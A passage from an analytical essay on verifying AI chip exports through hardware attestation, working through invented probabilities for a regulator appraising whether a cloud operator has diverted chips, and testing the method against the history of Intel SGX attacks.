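The costs are hard to compare because nobody has built either system in full. On-chip checks are cheap if existing chips are secure enough. If they are not, Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their approach also involves spying and questioning employees, and they warn that unrestrained verification could expose secrets and concentrate power.

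Cankaya wants a system that fits existing hardware and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $30 million, ideally less than $3 million. These are targets, and some of the components do not exist yet. The operator would also have to let the verifier monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch, and install sensors for radio and sound signals that could bypass the taps. In return, no confidential data would leave the site.

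For an American export regulator, adding checks to attestation is more practical. The regulator has little reason to fear that NVIDIA would help a smuggler, and few foreign cloud companies would accept so much supervision as a condition of buying chips. Between rival states, Cankaya's starting point seems right, because each side can afford to break attestation secretly and has good reason to do so. They could still collect signatures, which cost almost nothing, as long as nobody cuts back inspections because the signatures verify.

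### A graded rule

A second source is worth demanding when it is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. Let q be the probability of cheating after a valid attestation, L the loss from wrongly accepting a cheat, and C the cost of the second source. It catches a share 1 − m of the remaining cheats, so it is worth paying for when

q × (1 − m) × L > C.

Suppose q is 4.8% and L is $1.5 million. A check with m = 0.3 prevents an expected loss of about $50,000, which would justify a $20,000 visit. If m is 0.9, the check prevents an expected loss of only about $7,000, so it would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

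The rule below is an illustration for an appraiser who will accept a 2% probability of cheating.

| Decision | Prior | k | Further sources | Probability of cheating if every check passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a small licence for an operator with a good record | 5% | 0.2 | None | 1.0% |
| Approving another large shipment to a region with known smuggling | 20% | 0.2 | One, with m = 0.3 | 1.5% |
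| Certifying a rival state's chips under an agreement | 50% | 1 | Two, each with m = 0.1 | 1.0% |

Attestation alone can support a decision like the licence renewal, where suspicion is low and the regulator can reverse a mistake. It can also help a regulator decide whom to inspect first, provided good signatures never exempt anyone from random visits.

For the large shipment, the additional source of evidence must not depend on the chip's key. Random inspection by serial number is the best option available now. Signal delay would qualify only if the appraiser had good reason to think relays were much more common than stolen keys.

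For the rival state, the appraiser has to estimate m for the last source among forgers who have already passed the other one. For example, one bribe could defeat both an inspection and a network tap if the same guards protect the tap and escort the inspectors. None of these sources covers chips that the state has never declared, so the 1.0% applies only to the declared fleet.

Decisions against an operator need corroboration too. When cheating is rare, most failed checks come from honest operators, so a failure should lead to a repeat check and then a visit before anyone imposes a penalty. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

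If researchers publish a method that any owner can use to extract a chip model's keys, k rises to 1 for that model and the first two rows no longer hold. To stay within 2%, the operator with a good record would need another source with m no higher than 0.39. The large shipment would need m no higher than 0.08, which would probably take two sources.

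## One fleet appraised over four years, and whether the numbers deserve belief

An appraiser who follows one operator for years has to account for aging keys, inspections, public attacks and second sources in a single running estimate. In the example below, a regulator does this for a foreign cloud company. All the numbers are invented.

### Two years, then an inspection

The regulator has licensed 10,000 AI chips to the company and assigns a 20% prior probability that the company is cheating, meaning that it has secretly moved 100 of the chips (about a dozen servers) to a forbidden country. The regulator has a list of chip identities and expects an attestation from every chip, so a cheating company has to forge attestations for the missing 100.

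Each year, a cheat has a 2% chance of acquiring a design-wide break and so never having to open a server. He also has a 3% chance each year of finding or buying a way to extract keys one chip at a time and using it on the chips he wants to move. We assume he can do neither at delivery, and that a cheat with a design-wide break doesn't bother with extraction.

After two years k is 9.5%, so if 1,000 of 5,000 such companies are cheating, 95 of those 1,000 return valid attestations for every chip, as do all 4,000 honest companies. The probability that a company with valid attestations for every chip is cheating is 95/4,095, or 2.3%.

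The regulator now announces an inspection and examines every server for signs of tampering. With a few weeks' notice, a cheat can bring a dozen servers back, so the regulator doesn't count finding all the chips present as evidence of honesty. Of the 95 remaining cheats, 39 have a design-wide break and 56 have extracted keys. Inspectors recognise 80% of extractions, so they catch 45 cheats and miss 11. That leaves 50 cheats among 4,050 companies, or 1.2%. Perfect inspectors would have caught all 56, but the other 39 would still have passed, and the probability would be 1.0%.

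### From the inspection to year four

A company that was honest at month 24 may have started cheating since, perhaps because it has only now learned to forge attestations. At each later date the regulator therefore starts again from the same 20% prior and gives no credit for attestations the company passed earlier. The regulator still takes the inspection into account, because it rules out most extractions before the inspection date.

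| Month | Event | Assumption behind the change | Cheats per 1,000 who would pass | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delivery | Nobody has copied a key yet | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | Valid attestations | Constant rates of 2% and 3% a year | 49 | 1.2% |
| 24 | Valid attestations | Same rates | 95 | 2.3% |
| 24 | Clean inspection | Finds 80% of extractions and no design-wide breaks | 50 | 1.2% |
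| 30 | Valid attestations | Same rates | 73 | 1.8% |
| 30 | Public attack on a related product | 10% chance that it works on these chips too | 161 | 3.9% |
| 36 | Valid attestations | Same rates | 181 | 4.3% |
| 36 | New keys | Half of those who extracted keys lose the ability to forge | 119 | 2.9% |
| 42 | Valid attestations | Same rates | 140 | 3.4% |
| 42 | Surprise count, nothing missing | 30% of forgers would pass it | 42 | 1.0% |
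| 48 | Valid attestations | Same rates; the old count earns no credit | 160 | 3.8% |

The attack at month 30 resembles the real Milan case. Anyone who relied on AMD's later processors had to ask whether the same method would work on them, and the published diagnoses suggest different answers. Shen and Qin attribute part of their attack to an architectural oversight, which later designs could share. Asad and colleagues blame a chain of firmware flaws and not the way AMD derives its keys, which makes the attack less likely to work on later processors. The 10% in the table is the kind of guess an appraiser would have to make when diagnoses differ like this.

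AMD's design also shows why new keys might stop only some of the thieves. The chip hashes its root seed repeatedly to produce a signing key, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief who copied only one version's key can calculate the keys for older firmware but not for newer. If every thief in the example had taken the seed, the new keys would have stopped none of them. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) points out that AMD's technology has no mechanism to limit how long such secrets remain usable.

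In the surprise count at month 42, the regulator arrives with 120 serial numbers drawn at random and asks to see those chips. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing, the chance that all 120 are present is 0.99¹²⁰, or 30%. Six months later the count is out of date, because the company could have moved chips the week after it. The estimated probability of forgery is then 3.8%, and a second surprise count would lower it to 1.2%. Without any inspections, counts or key replacements, it would be 6.2%.

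### Which guess matters most

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the 1.0% figure for month 42. The yearly rates range from a fifth of the original guess to five times it.

| Input | Original value | Range | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of cheating | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.2% to 4.0% |
| Share of forgers who pass the surprise count | 30% | 5% to 90% | 0.2% to 3.0% |
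| Yearly rate of design-wide breaks | 2% | 0.4% to 10% | 0.7% to 2.5% |
| Chance that the public attack works on these chips | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| Share of key thieves stopped by new keys | 50% | 100% to 0% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Yearly rate of extraction | 3% | 0.6% to 15% | 0.9% to 1.5% |
| Share of extractions that inspectors recognise | 80% | 100% to 10% | 1.0% to 1.2% |

The prior affects the answer most, and no study of the chip will narrow it. The surprise count has the second-largest effect, and its usefulness depends on how many chips are missing. Almost any cheat who has moved 250 chips would fail it, while one who has moved only ten would pass about nine times in ten. The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by drawing more serial numbers. If he draws 300 instead of 120, the share of forgers who pass falls from 30% to 5% when 100 chips are missing, and the estimated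 probability of cheating falls from 1.0% to 0.2%.

Among the technical guesses, the rate of design-wide breaks matters more than the rate of extraction, because inspections and new keys remove some extractors but neither helps against a design-wide break. The inspectors' skill at month 24 hardly matters by month 42, because most of the remaining forgers either learned to forge after the inspection or never needed to open a server.

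Changing one input at a time understates how much the answer can vary. The probability ranges from 0.02% when the first three inputs in the table are all at their best to 24% when all three are at their worst.

### When a check pays

Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. As before, a check is worth paying for when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost.

Suppose that the loss is $10 million and that the regulator is at month 48, with an estimate of 3.8%. A surprise count of 120 chips costs $50,000 and catches 70% of cheats. It pays whenever the probability of cheating is above

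50,000/(0.7 × 10,000,000) = 0.7%.

A surprise count of all 10,000 chips costs $500,000 and would catch any cheating, so it is worth the money when the probability of forgery is above 5%. At 3.8%, the regulator should order the small count instead.

The small count is worth its cost for any prior above about 4%, so even a government that trusts the company and starts at 5% should want it. Nobody needs to settle whether the estimate should be 2% or 6% before deciding on this check. The full count is worth its cost only if the prior is above about 25%, which is close enough to the regulator's 20% that a modest disagreement about the prior can reverse the decision. When both checks are available, the full count costs an extra $450,000 and catches the remaining 30% of cheats, which is worthwhile only if the probability of cheating is above 15%.

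The size of the loss is also a political judgement. If the loss is put at $100 million, both thresholds fall by a factor of ten and both checks are worth their cost. A treaty inspectorate that regards a single undetected violation as intolerable will order every check it can afford, and will use its estimate of k only to decide which to do first.

*Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (defuse.ca, 2023) recommends waiting until researchers find only about one attestation-breaking bug every three years before placing much trust in this kind of hardware, and then only for less critical uses. If an operator could exploit such bugs as they appeared, k would reach 28% within a year. A valid attestation would then leave a 1.5% probability of cheating for an operator with a 5% prior, but 6.6% for one with a 20% prior. The same rate of bugs can therefore be acceptable for one licence and too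 high for another. The analysis also says that relying on the hardware will never be safe against attackers with large resources and physical access, which amounts to setting k to 1.

### The charge of false precision

Even if the arithmetic is right, the 3.8% is open to objection, because nobody has measured the yearly chance that a company secretly learns to forge an AI chip's attestations. The figure comes from multiplying guesses together, but an official who reads it in a briefing may assume from the decimal point that it was measured. That worry is reasonable, and "probably honest, but we can't rule out forgery" would at least make the uncertainty clear.

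The regulator could instead report a range, saying that the probability at year four is between 0.8% and 14% for priors from 5% to 50%, and that the small count is worth doing across that whole range. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting 3.8% alone, and it directs attention to the decision. But the ends of the range are also guesses, and if he widens every input until no critic objects, the range will support any decision. Describing the risk in words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem either, because an official who declines to inspect has acted as if the probability were below some threshold, whether or not he has written one down.

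*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) also points out that a claim that a system will fail is untestable without a time limit, since the failure could always come later. An appraiser who says "This key could be stolen" can never be proved wrong, whereas one who says "There is a 5% chance a year that someone will publish a method" can turn out badly wrong within a few years and be corrected.

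### Asking experts, and testing them

When data are missing, the nuclear industry and others ask experts to estimate the numbers. Cooke's method, or the Classical Model, also tests the experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions. Each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and those who did best on the seed questions contributed most to the forecasts.

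*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the two scores that determine an expert's weight. Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside the expert's intervals as often as the expert said it would. Informativeness is higher when the intervals are narrower. The weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero if calibration is below a cutoff.

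Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The first expert's intervals contain eight of the true values, split evenly around his middle estimates, with one of the other two below its interval and one above. His score on the usual calibration measure, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance, is 0.83. The second expert's intervals contain only four true values, with three below and three above, and his score is 0.0018. Even if his narrower intervals make him two and a half times as informative, he receives about 0.5% of the combined weight, however senior he is.

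Cooke's method of weighting experts by performance has a good record, but one open to dispute. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens across 45 cases. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them, and in 27 they also beat the single best expert. But the comparison used the same score, calibration multiplied by informativeness, both to set the weights and to judge the results, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

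Good seed questions are hard to find for AI chips. An analyst could ask how quickly computer makers released fixes for SGX flaws, but the people best qualified to judge an attack on a chip may already know the answer. More seed questions give better estimates of the experts' scores, but ten questions about SGX may test little more than one or two would, because the attacks are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. A more serious limit is that seed questions must have known answers, so they will all concern breaks that became public. An expert who predicts public breaks well may have no special insight into those a state keeps secret.

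*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied structured elicitation to a related problem, how far AI helps cyberattackers. It used a different procedure, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The panel was nine specialists, chosen by availability. One model of a ransomware attack, with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, required 50 estimates from each expert, each with an interval and a written rationale. The process took weeks or months, and to reduce the load, the researchers did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also describes putting the questions to a simulated panel of language models. This is much cheaper, but the models' training data may include the answers to any seed question based on published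 attacks.

The fleet case needs only seven inputs, so a panel could cover it in a day or two. Its members would have to give their views on secret breaks, and some of those who know the most about them would not be free to answer.

### What an appraiser of Intel SGX would have said in 2017

The method can also be tested on an older product. Intel's first processors with SGX went on sale in 2015. By the end of 2017, nobody had published an extraction of an SGX attestation key, just as nobody has so far published one for an AI chip.

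An appraiser at the time would have found plenty of warnings. Aumasson (2016), in *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice*, listed limits that Intel had documented, including attacks that time a program's use of the processor's cache, its small fast memory. *Software Grand Exposure* (2017) showed that such attacks worked. Its attack observed 300 runs of a program that SGX was protecting and recovered 70% of a 2,048-bit private key, enough to calculate the rest. The key belonged to that program and not to Intel's attestation system, so an optimist could still blame the program's author. Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2017) went further in *Secure Processors Part II*. Under the heading "Intel SGX is Not the Answer", they complained that Intel's threat model left out attacks that ordinary software could carry out, and that Intel had published too little for outsiders to judge the design. The complaint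 about secrecy now applies to NVIDIA's system too, which Gu and colleagues describe as proprietary and hard to inspect.

Within weeks, in February 2018, *SgxPectre Attacks* reported taking attestation keys from Intel's own signed software, and it claims to be the first work to do so. defuse.ca dates the change to August, when *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) reported extracting keys that affected millions of devices. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues had told Intel in January. The lack of public reports at the end of 2017 was therefore already almost worthless as evidence.

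The survey by van Schaik and colleagues covers eight Intel platforms launched between 2015 and 2021. Within three calendar years of launch, every one was affected by an attack that could leak protected data. The median was one year. Several platforms were affected by the same attack, so the eight results are not independent. The survey lists new attacks of this kind in every year from 2018 to 2023 except 2021.

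Suppose three forecasters had stated each year's chance of such an attack in advance. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if an attack appeared and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. One who used Laplace's rule, starting at 25% after two years without an attack and revising every January, would have scored 0.32. One who always said 5%, the annual rate assumed for the chips in the fleet case, would have scored 0.75.

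That 5% was a guess about an operator's chance of acquiring a forging method, not about publications on SGX. Still, the result should worry anyone comfortable with 5%. At 50% a year, k would reach 63% after two years, and the probability of cheating after a valid attestation would be 14% instead of 2.3%. Laplace's rule performed better, which suggests that being willing to revise a rate matters more than the first guess, although this kind of revision depends on attacks becoming public.

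The SGX test also shows errors that no choice of rate would have fixed. In the older attestation scheme, a processor signed as an anonymous member of a group, so a verifier could not tell which chip had signed. *CacheOut* (2020) explains that one stolen key therefore undermined the whole system. An appraiser who modelled single-chip extraction and design-wide breaks separately, as the regulator does in the fleet case, would have assumed that the theft of one key affected only one chip.

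When Costan and colleagues wrote, SGX's memory encryption was meant to detect tampering and the replay of old data, and they knew of no successful attempt to tap the address lines to memory. Intel later brought SGX to larger servers with different memory encryption that lacks both protections, and the memory-bus attacks of 2025 worked against it. Even a careful 2017 estimate of physical risk would have described different hardware from what the later servers used.

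SGX is a harsh test because researchers could study it with software on inexpensive computers, and it gets attention now because it broke so often. Its record is better evidence that rates well above 5% are possible than that they are typical.

### Forgeries that nobody discovers

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities because they find out whether it rained. Herley assumes that in security, too, people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and notes that otherwise no claim about outcomes can be falsified. This assumption fails for attestation, because an appraiser never hears about a forgery that succeeds.

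Suppose an appraiser assigns a 3.8% probability of cheating to each of 1,000 operators and is exactly right, so 38 of them are cheating. If one cheat in five is eventually exposed, the record will show about eight cases, or 0.8% of appraisals. A colleague who had estimated 0.8% would then look perfectly calibrated. An appraiser who adjusts his method to match this record will trust attestations more because most of the forgers weren't caught.

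The appraiser can still test some of the inputs separately. He could hire a team to open a few dozen servers and see how many his inspectors notice, or ask an operator to remove some chips before a surprise count. He can also score forecasts of public breaks every January. The staged tests measure the checks against people he has hired, who may be less skilled than a state's engineers and have less to lose. They don't measure how often an adversary acquires a secret design-wide break, and that rate had the largest effect of any technical rate in the fleet case.
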